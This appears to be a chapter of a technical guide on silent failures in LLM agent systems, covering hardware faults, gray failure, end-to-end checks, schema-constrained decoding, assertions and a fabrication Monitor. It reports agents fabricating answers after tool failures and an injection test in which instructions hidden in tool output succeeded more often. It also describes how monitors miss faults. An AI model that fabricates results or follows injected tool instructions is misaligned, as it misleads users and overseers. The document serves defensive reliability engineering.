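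The stronger model wasn't always safer. In another group, Table-Critic, the researchers told the checking agent to accept another agent's answers without verifying them, then inserted errors into those answers. The group kept 6% of its tasks with GPT-5, which mostly followed the instruction, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it.

Hardware faults, the original concern of fault-tolerant computing, can also damage a model. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues studied this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) by flipping two random bits in one of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They made 6,814 agent runs, including more than 2,400 without a fault. On a smart-home benchmark, accuracy fell only from 75.6% without a fault to 71.4% with one.

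Many of the failures were obvious, with the model repeating a single token until it reached the length limit or producing tool calls that the program couldn't parse. In a few runs, though, it stayed fluent and issued a valid action that contained an error, such as a wrong number. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these silent failures but no count.

They also tested one damaged model on a whole benchmark, chosen because its fault had let an attack succeed. Instructions that an attacker had hidden in the tools' output worked in 43% of cases, up from 31% before the damage. The model did its ordinary tasks as well as before, so a routine functional test would have found nothing wrong with it.

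### Silent failures in daily use

Wu's record of one personal-assistant agent shows how long silent failures last in a running system and who finds them, which experiments don't show. In each of the 22 incidents recorded, the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The shortest of these silent failures lasted 13 hours and the longest 60 days.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that something looked wrong. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. According to Wu's own audit, these would have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents.

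Only four of the 22 incidents, including the "Hugging Face platform crisis", were "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turned an internal error into believable false output. In another, an automatic alert landed in the chat history. Half an hour later the user asked an unrelated question, and the assistant replied with instructions to change the computer's security settings. In a third, the assistant read a list of research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. In the fourth, a model call failed, and ordinary code filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it.

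The cases that involve a model closely resemble silent ingestion. In the experiments, however, explicit errors mostly led to honest reports, whereas the text behind the "platform crisis" was a series of error messages. The model probably failed to treat these messages as a sign of failure because it received them as material to summarise rather than as the reply to a failed call.

The other 18 incidents are mostly ordinary software problems. The 60-day silent failure was a backup job that the operating system had blocked. The 13-hour one began when the agent saved notes under a file name that the system reserved for a control file, and every reply to the user then arrived empty. A better model would not have fixed the backup job, so the silent failures counted in an agent system shouldn't all be attributed to the model.

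Wu's numbers come from a single system, and no independent coders classified the incidents. The AI model Claude helped classify them and also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The collection includes only incidents that had a silent phase, so it leaves out problems that the tests caught at once and makes the tests look worse. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner. Failures that nobody has found are missing too, and some of them may have stayed silent for longer than 60 days.

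## Finding the reliability patterns that need an error signal

Engineers protect services with standard techniques, or patterns, such as repeating a failed call or switching to a backup. Most of these do nothing until an event triggers them, and that event is usually an error message or a missing reply. An engineer can audit a system by asking three questions about each pattern in it:

1. What event triggers the pattern?
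2. Does a silent semantic failure produce that event?
3. If not, what must the engineer add?

For example, if the invoice program retries only after a reported error, the retry, like the spare reader, never runs for the 50 wrong records. To trigger retries for these records, the company must add a check that rejects wrong records and reports each rejection as an error.

### What a missing signal costs over 20 steps

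Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step fails 2% of the time independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. Without retries, the task succeeds with probability 0.98^20, or 66.8%.

Suppose the program retries each failed step once. If failures are loud, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chain succeeds with probability 0.9996^20, or 99.2%. If failures are silent, the retry never runs and the chain's success probability stays at 66.8%. Without an error signal, each step would have to fail 50 times less often for the chain to reach 99.2%.

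Most real components fail in both ways. If five out of six failures are silent, as with the invoice reader, the retry raises the success rate only to 71.4%.

### The audit table

| Pattern | What triggers it | Effect on a silent semantic failure | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply by the deadline | Never fires | A separate check on content |
| Heartbeat (a regular "still running" message) or health check | A missed message or failed probe | Never fires | Test inputs with known answers |
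| Retry | An error or timeout | Fires only with a detector | A check whose rejection counts as an error |
| Circuit breaker (stops calls to a component after repeated errors) | Too many errors in a short time | Fires only with a detector | Rejected outputs in the error count |
| Failover (switches to a backup) | The main component stops responding | Fires only with a detector | A detector, and a backup without the same fault |
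| Checkpoint (a saved state to return to) | A decision to go back | Useful only with a detector | A detector, and a state saved before the error |
| Replication | A replica stops, or outputs differ | Fires only if the replicas disagree | A comparison of outputs, and replicas that make different mistakes |
| Idempotent operation (repeating it changes nothing) | None | Prevents duplicates, but not a wrong first action | An identifier fixed before the model runs |
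| Isolation of components | None | Limits how far the damage spreads | Limits on what the component may do |
| Logging | None | Helps people find the affected records later | Inputs and outputs as well as errors |

When no detector exists, a person has to notice the problem. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incident reports from systems that combine models with search, tools and other components. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The collection includes only incidents with a documented cause, so it leaves out silent failures that nobody has found.

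Retries, circuit breakers and failover are missing an acceptance test, which decides whether to use an output or try an alternative. Paul and Nandy likewise say that circuit breakers must monitor output quality as well as status codes. They also placed quality checks between components, which caught 73% of silent degradation. That figure comes from one test system with six components and faults they chose themselves.

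Idempotent operations need more care with a model than with ordinary code. Suppose the bank accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, and the program starts again from the scan. If the model now reads a different amount, and the program builds the payment's identifier from the record's contents, the retry gets a different identifier and the bank makes both payments. An identifier taken from the scanned file prevents this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes another safeguard, checking whether the action has already taken effect before retrying it.

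"Isolation" can also mean either separating components' resources or limiting their authority. Paul and Nandy gave each component its own memory, connections and call quota, which cut the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%. Separate resources contain overload, but they don't stop a wrong amount, which passes through the normal interface and uses no extra memory. The invoice reader needs limits on its authority, such as permission to pay only suppliers already on file, up to a set amount.

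An engineer should test the answers in the table by feeding the system a record that is well-formed but wrong and checking which patterns it triggers. Standard fault tests often omit this case. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, includes a tool that injects six kinds of fault: timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors, slow replies, partial replies and malformed data. A system could handle all six and still have no protection against a plausible wrong value.

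Detectors need the same kind of test. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. This was discovered only when someone deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

### Recovery with and without a signal

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested recovery under both conditions in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. Their orchestrator, the program that runs an agent's steps and handles failures, classifies each failure by its signal and picks a matching remedy, such as retrying after a timeout or searching again when data is out of date. A verifier then checks the result, and a rejection counts as another failure signal.

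This design was compared with four simpler ones on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools. The ReAct-style design alternates between reasoning and acting. Full replanning discards the failed attempt and makes a new plan.

In one experiment the tools failed detectably, for instance by timing out or returning malformed data. In another they returned plausible but wrong outputs in a valid format. The table shows success rates averaged over the same four nominal fault intensities, from 0 to 0.3.

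| Design | Detectable faults | Plausible wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no recovery | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Retry only | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| ReAct-style | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Full replanning | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| Self-healing with verifier | 99.6% | 100.0% |

(The study's headline figures for detectable faults also include intensities of 0.4 and 0.5. They are 98.8% for self-healing, 94.5% for retry only and 70.1% for the fixed workflow.)

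Retrying added 18 points when faults were detectable and 0.6 points when they weren't. The 0.6 points probably came from chance. When the faults were wrong outputs, the retry design made the same average number of calls as the fixed workflow, 1.74 per task, so the retries apparently never ran. The random seed for the faults depended partly on the design, so some designs could have drawn slightly easier faults than others.

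Without its verifier, the self-healing design succeeded in 82.4% of runs where the faults were wrong outputs, the lowest rate of all. With detectable faults, removing the verifier left success at 99.3% and saved one call per task. A team that tested only detectable faults could reasonably conclude that the verifier was a waste of money and remove the one part that helps with silent failures.

The experiment shows that the recovery methods could fix wrong outputs once something detected them, but the 100% doesn't show how well a real verifier would work. The verifier in the experiment used the tasks' own success criteria, which are close to an answer key, and a company has no answer key for a new invoice. The researchers also built the tasks and faults themselves. In a small trial with a live model, adding the verifier raised success from 29 to 30 runs out of 30, which is too small a difference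 to tell us much.

### Gray failure

Cloud engineers had trouble with misleading health checks well before they used language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes cases from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which users had problems that the monitoring did not detect. In one case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network trouble, for example because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats kept arriving because they reached the monitor through a program on the same physical host, which used a different route. No recovery started until a customer reported the problem.

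The gray failure model has three parts. An observer collects evidence about the system's health, a reactor starts recovery when the observer detects a problem, and applications use the system and make their own observations of its health. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

| | Application finds it healthy | Application finds it unhealthy |
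|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Early warning or false alarm | Detected failure, such as a crash |

Redundancy can make gray failure worse. Suppose a request goes out to m servers, reaching each through one of n central network switches chosen at random. The chance that it uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7%. The network routes around a dead switch but not around one that randomly drops data, so a single bad switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches adds parts that can fail this way.

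Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar failure in a model service. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs, which degraded the answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problem, and the company investigated because users kept complaining. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so a second attempt was likely to have the same fault, which the 20-step calculation assumes doesn't happen.

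*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the term "gray failure" to agents that still return valid responses but have become worse at some tasks. A single wrong payment record is harder to detect than that decline. The payment program finds no error in the record, so the observer and the application both report a healthy system. By Huang and colleagues' definition, the error becomes a gray failure only when somebody, perhaps the supplier, notices it. According to Wu, a gray failure gives the detector no signal, while fail-plausible output gives the person reading it a false one.

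Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what applications experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers. The company could similarly run invoices with known totals through the reader every hour. This would reveal a general decline, such as one after a model update, but not a misreading of one supplier's invoice. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that examines an agent system's finished products every day but can't change them. Such programs can fail too. An earlier one in Wu's system found real problems but also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

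### Where the decisive check has to sit

A system can have many checks and still miss an error that occurs between them. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) use the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk, a memory chip, the network or a bug in the copying software could damage the file. Engineers could strengthen every stage separately, but they would still have to trust all the software between the stages.

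The alternative is to check the finished copy. Computer B reads the file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the content does. Computer A compares this with the checksum of the original and starts the transfer again if they differ. This check covers every stage, and the program needs it however reliable the network is. The end-to-end argument is that only the application at the ends has the information needed for the complete check.

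A network at M.I.T. corrupted files without signalling an error. It verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But the checksum didn't protect data inside a gateway's memory, and one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied there. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

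For the invoice reader, a 200 status code and a successful parse are like the checksums between gateways. The decisive check compares the payment with the invoice, and it has to run after the last program that can change the record. If it runs right after the model, a later program can still turn 1.250 into 1.25 without being detected.

A workflow can also drop steps. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), a workflow built with the LangGraph framework dropped a step in 3 of 19 test scenarios, with no error and no log entry. Only comparing the completed work with the requested work would have revealed the omissions.

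End-to-end tests before release cannot replace this check. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026 that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in a programming tool. The change that caused it had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Saltzer and colleagues' check runs on every transfer, including in situations that no one thought to test before release.

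Earlier checks still save work, because they let the program repeat one step instead of the whole task. Suppose the 20-step chain has only one check, a perfect one at the end, and starts again after each failure. Since 66.8% of runs succeed, it needs about 1.5 runs on average. A chain of 100 such steps succeeds only 13% of the time and needs about 7.5 runs.

The file is easier to check than the invoice because the copy must be identical to the original, which a checksum can verify. No such calculation can verify that a payment record correctly reflects a scanned page. An engineer can use the end-to-end argument to decide where to put the check, but not how to build it.

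Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and stress that the designer must identify the ends carefully. If the scanned invoice is one end, an invoice for goods that never arrived will still pass a perfect check. To catch that, the company must also compare the payment with the order and the delivery note.

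## Enforcing output format with schemas

Some of the invoice reader's loud failures are outputs that the program can't parse. Engineers can prevent nearly all of these with constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing anything that breaks a given format. But constrained decoding can also turn a loud failure into a silent one.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks the next token.

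To constrain the decoder, an engineer first describes the permitted output in a schema. The usual language for this is JSON Schema, which lists the fields of a record, the type of each field and any limits on its values. For example, the amount must be a number and the currency must be one of three codes. The software then works as follows:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar or a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for what may follow in each state.
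2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again. An allowed token with probability p now has probability p/Z.
5. The decoder picks a token, the automaton moves to its next state, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the record is complete.

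Compiling the schema first saves a lot of work during generation. *GRID* (2026) points out that naive masking would require parsing the whole text so far for every candidate token at every step. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) timed two common tools. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile a schema, and XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

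If the software translates the schema correctly, every output that isn't cut off will parse and fit the schema, but its values may still be wrong. The mask blocks letters in the amount field but allows both 1.25 and 1,250, whichever is correct. Checking the values requires separate code.

### Failures that stay loud

The guarantee covers only complete outputs. If the model reaches its length limit in the middle of a record, the closing bracket is missing and the parser rejects the text, so the calling program still has to handle parse errors. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports valid JSON in only 96.2% of runs with the constraint switched on.

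The software may also not support every feature of the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools on about 10,000 schemas from real software, and four of those tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which sorts the language's features into 45 categories. A tool that can't handle a feature may either refuse to compile the schema, which is a loud failure that occurs before the model reads any invoices, or ignore the rule and carry on.

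| Tool | Categories with compile errors | Categories where invalid output got through |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 8 |
| Llamacpp | 37 | 7 |
| Guidance | 25 | 1 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 38 |

XGrammar looks the most reliable based on error messages alone. The tools have probably changed since these early 2025 results, but running an ordinary validator on the finished record is an easy precaution. It reports any broken rule that the decoder ignored.

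### How a schema can silence a failure

Suppose an invoice shows an amount but no currency. In this made-up example, each possible answer for the currency field is one token, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.60 and splits the remaining 0.40 among three currencies. The schema allows only those three currencies, so the mask removes "unknown" and the decoder divides the other probabilities by 0.40.

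| Value | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | 0 |
| EUR | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| USD | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| GBP | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Without the constraint, the most likely output is "unknown", which the payment program rejects. The constraint makes EUR the most likely output, so the payment goes through. The recorded probability is 0.625, which looks fairly confident. The record omits the 0.40, which would have been a useful warning that most of the probability lay outside the schema.

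A required field can have the same effect. If the schema requires a bank account number and the page doesn't show one, the model has to invent one.

The remedy is to add a value for doubt, such as "cannot tell" or null, JSON's empty value. The prompt has to name this value and explain when to use it, because the mask doesn't move the probability of "unknown" to null. If the model gives null a probability of 0.01, the output is still EUR. When the model does return the value for doubt, the calling program must treat it as a sign of doubt, for instance by sending the invoice to a clerk. If the program fills in the company's usual currency instead, the failure is silent again.

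Suppose that 4 of the reader's 10 loud failures are unparseable texts, and that a schema without a value for doubt turns them into 1 correct and 3 wrong records. The total number of failures drops from 60 to 59 and the error log gets shorter, but silent failures rise from 50 to 53. (This is a what-if, and the baseline stays at 10 and 50.)

### Masking one token at a time

Longer fields have another problem because the mask checks only whether the text so far could still become valid, not how likely the model was to make it valid.

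Suppose the schema lists the suppliers on file, including Nordwind GmbH, and an invoice arrives from a new supplier called Nordlicht AG (both fictional). The decoder accepts "Nord" because a listed name begins with it. At the next step, the mask removes "licht" and leaves only "wind". The record names the wrong company, and the system reports no error.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits at random and the grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Half of all runs start with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time. If the mask preserved the model's equal weighting of the allowed strings, each would have a probability of 1/17.

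Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to correct this. As Lee and colleagues explain, its target is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and renormalised once. One way to do this is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The weights are then 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for 1, which renormalise to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

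For real schemas, this chance is hard to calculate. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes it exactly for some simple grammars, and other methods estimate it by sampling. A program could also let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, which gives the right distribution but may take many attempts. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion to reduce computation.

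None of this helps with the missing currency. EUR has 0.25 of the remaining 0.40 probability, so even a perfectly aligned decoder gives it a probability of 0.625. The decoder also can't output a correct value for Nordlicht AG until the schema has a value for "not on file".

### Valid records with wrong values

Format compliance and correctness need to be measured separately. Chavan measured both on 14 small tasks, using five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All outputs fit the schema when a constraint enforced it, compared with 78.6% to 100%, depending on the model, without the constraint.

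Some of the content improved as well. Two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and the constraint turned them into proper numbers with the right values. But when a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model only ever requested the search, and the schema accepted this because it required just one action. Another model, under XGrammar, requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema can force a second action but can't make it a sensible one. (Chavan worked alone and wrote the tasks by hand.)

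Larger models also return wrong values in valid records. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. On the text passages, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but fewer than half of its records were right in every field. The highest share of individual values that any model got right was 83.0% on text passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

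The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the key said "American". The researchers work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. The main test included the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it. Enforcing it for three models on the meeting transcripts changed the share of correct values only slightly, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, shows most directly how loud failures become silent. Three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved short arithmetic, logic and text problems. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer. Ray's figures fit the categories of the fault model:

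| | Correct and usable | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 12.0% | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| Schema enforced | 11.0% | 0.0% | 88.9% |

The share of usable answers fell by only one point, which may be due to chance. On net, nearly every loud failure became a silent one. A program that retries after a parse error, or passes the input to a person, could have acted on the 38.5%.

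In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Its output always fitted the schema, with or without enforcement, but 91.5% of the entries were correct without enforcement and only 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations that a calendar program would accept, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

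Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a required format makes models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on several reasoning tasks and found that accuracy usually fell as the format rules became stricter. Strict formats often helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list.

Part of the loss came from the order of the output. On a task that asked for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. With an enforced schema, the newer GPT-4o mini scored lower than in free text on school maths (91.7% versus 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% versus 83.1%).

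In a reply the same year, Will Kurt blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran the reasoning tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with Kurt's prompts. With every tool they tried, the model did at least as well as it had without constraints, and its school maths score rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%.

Lee and colleagues separated two possible causes of lost accuracy, the request for a format in the prompt and the mask in the decoder. Across six open-weight models (which anyone can download), the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing from the request. But the accuracy of one of these, GPT-5.4 nano, collapsed when the decoder enforced formats other than JSON. On maths problems in XML, it sometimes filled the answer field with "Proceed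 to solve by algebraic constraints." A parser would accept this answer because it is valid XML.

The newest study, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), compared outputs with and without the mask, using the same prompt and expected format. On eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains came from schemas that included a known fact about the answer, such as its exact number of letters.

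They also prove that masking can't make an answer that fits the schema less likely. If the answer had probability P before masking, it has P/(Z₁ × Z₂ × …) afterwards, with one Z for each token, and no Z is greater than 1. Masking can still distort the distribution by making some answers, including wrong ones, much more likely. In the five-digit example, each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32, while 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2.

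The proof applies only when the right answer fits the schema and the reasoning stays the same. The schema rules out the right answer for the invoice with no currency, so "unknown" drops from 0.60 to zero. If the model has to reason inside the required format, as Lee and colleagues' models did, the effect can be positive or negative.

Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. The schema allowed the right duration, and the model's output was already valid without enforcement, so a mask that blocks only invalid text should have changed almost nothing. Something else probably differed, such as the prompt or a field order that the software imposed but the schema didn't require. Ray attributes such losses to the combination of model, prompt, decoder and schema, and found that one model's accuracy depended on which software served it.

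Despite the dispute, several of these studies recommend letting the model reason in free text and applying the schema only to the final record. When Lee and colleagues used one call to solve the problem and another to format the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. They expect format rules to harm simple extraction less than reasoning, so the invoice reader may gain little from a second call. That call also takes time and can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw.

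## Adding assertions and invariants

An assertion checks a condition that every correct output must meet, though some wrong outputs meet it too. An invariant is a condition that should stay true as the system runs, so code can check it before and after an action. When a check fails, the code raises an exception, which turns a silent failure into a detected one and can trigger a retry or alert a person.

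For the invoice reader, one such check takes two lines of Python:

```
if sum(line_items) != total:
    raise CheckFailed("line items do not sum to total")
```

The payment program runs this check before it pays anything. The amounts should be in whole cents, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly and 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't come out as exactly 0.3. Python skips its built-in `assert` statements in optimised mode, so using one for this check would make the failure silent again in that mode.

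### What each kind of check needs

The simplest checks need only one field of the record, while others need the source document or access to the whole system.

| Kind of check | What it needs | Example | A wrong record that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and type | One field | The amount is a positive number below 50,000 | 1.25 instead of 1,250 |
| Relation between fields | Several fields of one record | The line items sum to the total | The same misreading in the items and the total |
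| Agreement with a trusted record | A register, order or contract | The bank account is the one on file for the supplier | The wrong supplier, with that supplier's own account |
| Grounding | The source text | The invoice number occurs on the page | The order number in the invoice-number field |
| Recomputation | The source data and the rule for the calculation | Code works out the 2% discount itself | A discount on an invoice with a missing page |
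| State invariant | The system before and after the action | The debt to the supplier falls by exactly the amount paid | A wrong amount, booked correctly |

### Three checks on the invoice reader

Suppose the company adds three checks. The line items must sum to the total, the supplier must be on the company's register, and the due date must follow the invoice date. The checks catch 30 of the 50 wrong records in every 1,000 invoices (all figures in this example are fictional). The component now fails loudly on 40 invoices instead of 10 and silently on 20 instead of 50. It still fails on 60 in total, because the checks reject wrong records without correcting them.

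The company should also ask the model to include the line items and both dates in the record, because the checks use them even though the bank doesn't. The record also needs the invoice total, because the line items don't add up to the amount to pay when the company has already paid a deposit.

The supplier field has to be free text, because if the schema allows only registered suppliers, every record passes the register check, even when the invoice came from an unregistered supplier.

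This wrong record passes all three checks:

| Field | On the invoice | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Nordwind GmbH | Nordwind GmbH |
| Invoice date | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Due date | 2 April 2026 | 2 April 2026 |
| Only line item | 1.250 euros | 1.25 euros |
| Total | 1.250 euros | 1.25 euros |

The model misread the full stop as a decimal point both times, so the line item still equals the total. A grounding check that uses a simple text search would also pass the record, because it would find "1.25" inside "1.250". Comparing the total with the purchase order would catch the mistake, if the company has an order for every invoice.

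### Checks that query the source again

Sometimes nothing in a result shows that it is wrong. Suppose an agent asks the accounting system how many of Nordwind's unpaid invoices are overdue, but gets the name of the "overdue" filter slightly wrong. The system ignores the filter and returns the total number of Nordwind's unpaid invoices, with status code 200.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, detect this by sending extra queries. Let N be the count that the system returns for a set of conditions. Then:

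N(unpaid and overdue) + N(unpaid and not overdue) = N(unpaid)

If 3 of 12 unpaid invoices are overdue, a working system returns 3 for the overdue invoices, 9 for the rest, and 12 for all unpaid invoices. If it ignores the overdue filter, it returns 12 for all three queries. The first two counts add up to the third in any system that applies its filters correctly, so a mismatch proves that something is wrong even if nobody knows the right count.

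Silent failures are common. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, including databases of genes and scientific papers, and 11 of them failed silently at least once. Some ignored a filter, and one of the resulting counts was 691 times too large.

The researchers also compared ways of using such a check. Seven open-weight models answered counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records, while the server silently gave wrong counts.

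| Protection | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| The count check adds a warning to the result | 70.1% |
| The count check withholds the result | 1.7% |
| A model acting as judge blocks suspect results, without seeing the extra queries | 70.8% |
| The same judge blocks suspect results after seeing them | 6.1% |

The warning made almost no difference, although the agents noticed it. Their stated confidence dropped from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. A failed check therefore needs to stop the program from using the value, for example by raising an exception, rather than just add a note to the model's input. The judge's results show that blocking alone isn't enough, because the judge had no evidence to act on without the extra queries.

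For a company that needs answers, the checks are less useful than the 1.7% suggests, because agents with the checks mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count when faults were present. Some faults also leave the equation true, so checking it doesn't catch them. On new fault types, the checks reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A simpler check, comparing each request with the service's published list of parameters, may be enough in practice. Dip and colleagues tested the agents on nine real services, using documentation with one wrong filter name. The full set of checks cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, and the simpler check cut them to 21.0%.

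### The Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents fabricate answers after a tool fails, and built a Monitor to catch the fabrications. An early version used a language model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 blocked correct answers and 46 blocked wrong ones. The model was judging whether answers were correct without a way to verify them.

The later version leaves most of that decision to code. During a run, a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does nothing until a tool returns an error. It then reviews each of the agent's steps and can send advice up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies four stages:

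1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. It vetoes the answer if none of them occurs there.
2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again on the next turn.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it from the rows that the tools returned and vetoes a different result.
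4. **Drift.** A language model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the numbers.

Recomputation runs before the grounding check can reject an answer. When an agent correctly adds up a column, the total may not appear in any tool's output, so grounding alone could reject a correct answer. After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, which limits the harm from a false alarm.

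| Set-up, in runs with a fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Drift stage off | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents. The two Llama models gained most in correct answers, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Part of the overall gain may come from the advice rather than the checks, because the supervising model is stronger than any of the agents. Supervision also adds the most model calls. The Monitor made an average of 6.4 calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps, and the final four stages account for at most one call each time they run.

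The Monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the drift stage off it was 40.7%, no better than without a Monitor. A truncated table arrives without an error, so in 224 of 324 such runs the Monitor never acted. If an agent correctly adds up half a table, the code checks recompute the total from the same rows and get the same wrong answer. Catching this would take information from outside those rows, such as the number of rows in the full table.

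Recomputation also introduced errors. For example, when a task asked for a converted total, the code sometimes calculated the wrong quantity and rejected a correct answer.

### Writing good checks

Programmers vary a great deal in how well they write checks. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) asked 24 programmers to write checks for an aerospace program. Each worked alone, first writing checks from the specification and then adding checks to an existing version of the program. Some checks missed errors they could have detected because the programmer had put them in the wrong place, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Checks based on the specification did worse alone than when combined with checks based on the code.

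The checks nevertheless found faults that a vote among 28 versions of the program had missed on a million random inputs. A vote compares only final results, whereas a check can examine a program's intermediate values. Code can't read a model's internal state this way, but the invoice program can check what happens between its own steps, such as whether the extracted text has as many pages as the scan.

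*DSPy Assertions* (2023) added assertions to DSPy, a framework for writing programs that chain several model calls. The developer supplied a condition, for instance that a search query must be no longer than 100 characters, and an error message. If the output broke the condition, the framework prompted the model again with its earlier output and the error message. When the retries ran out, "Assert" stopped the program with an exception, which alerted the calling program to the failure. "Suggest" logged the failure and continued, so the failure remained silent to the calling program.

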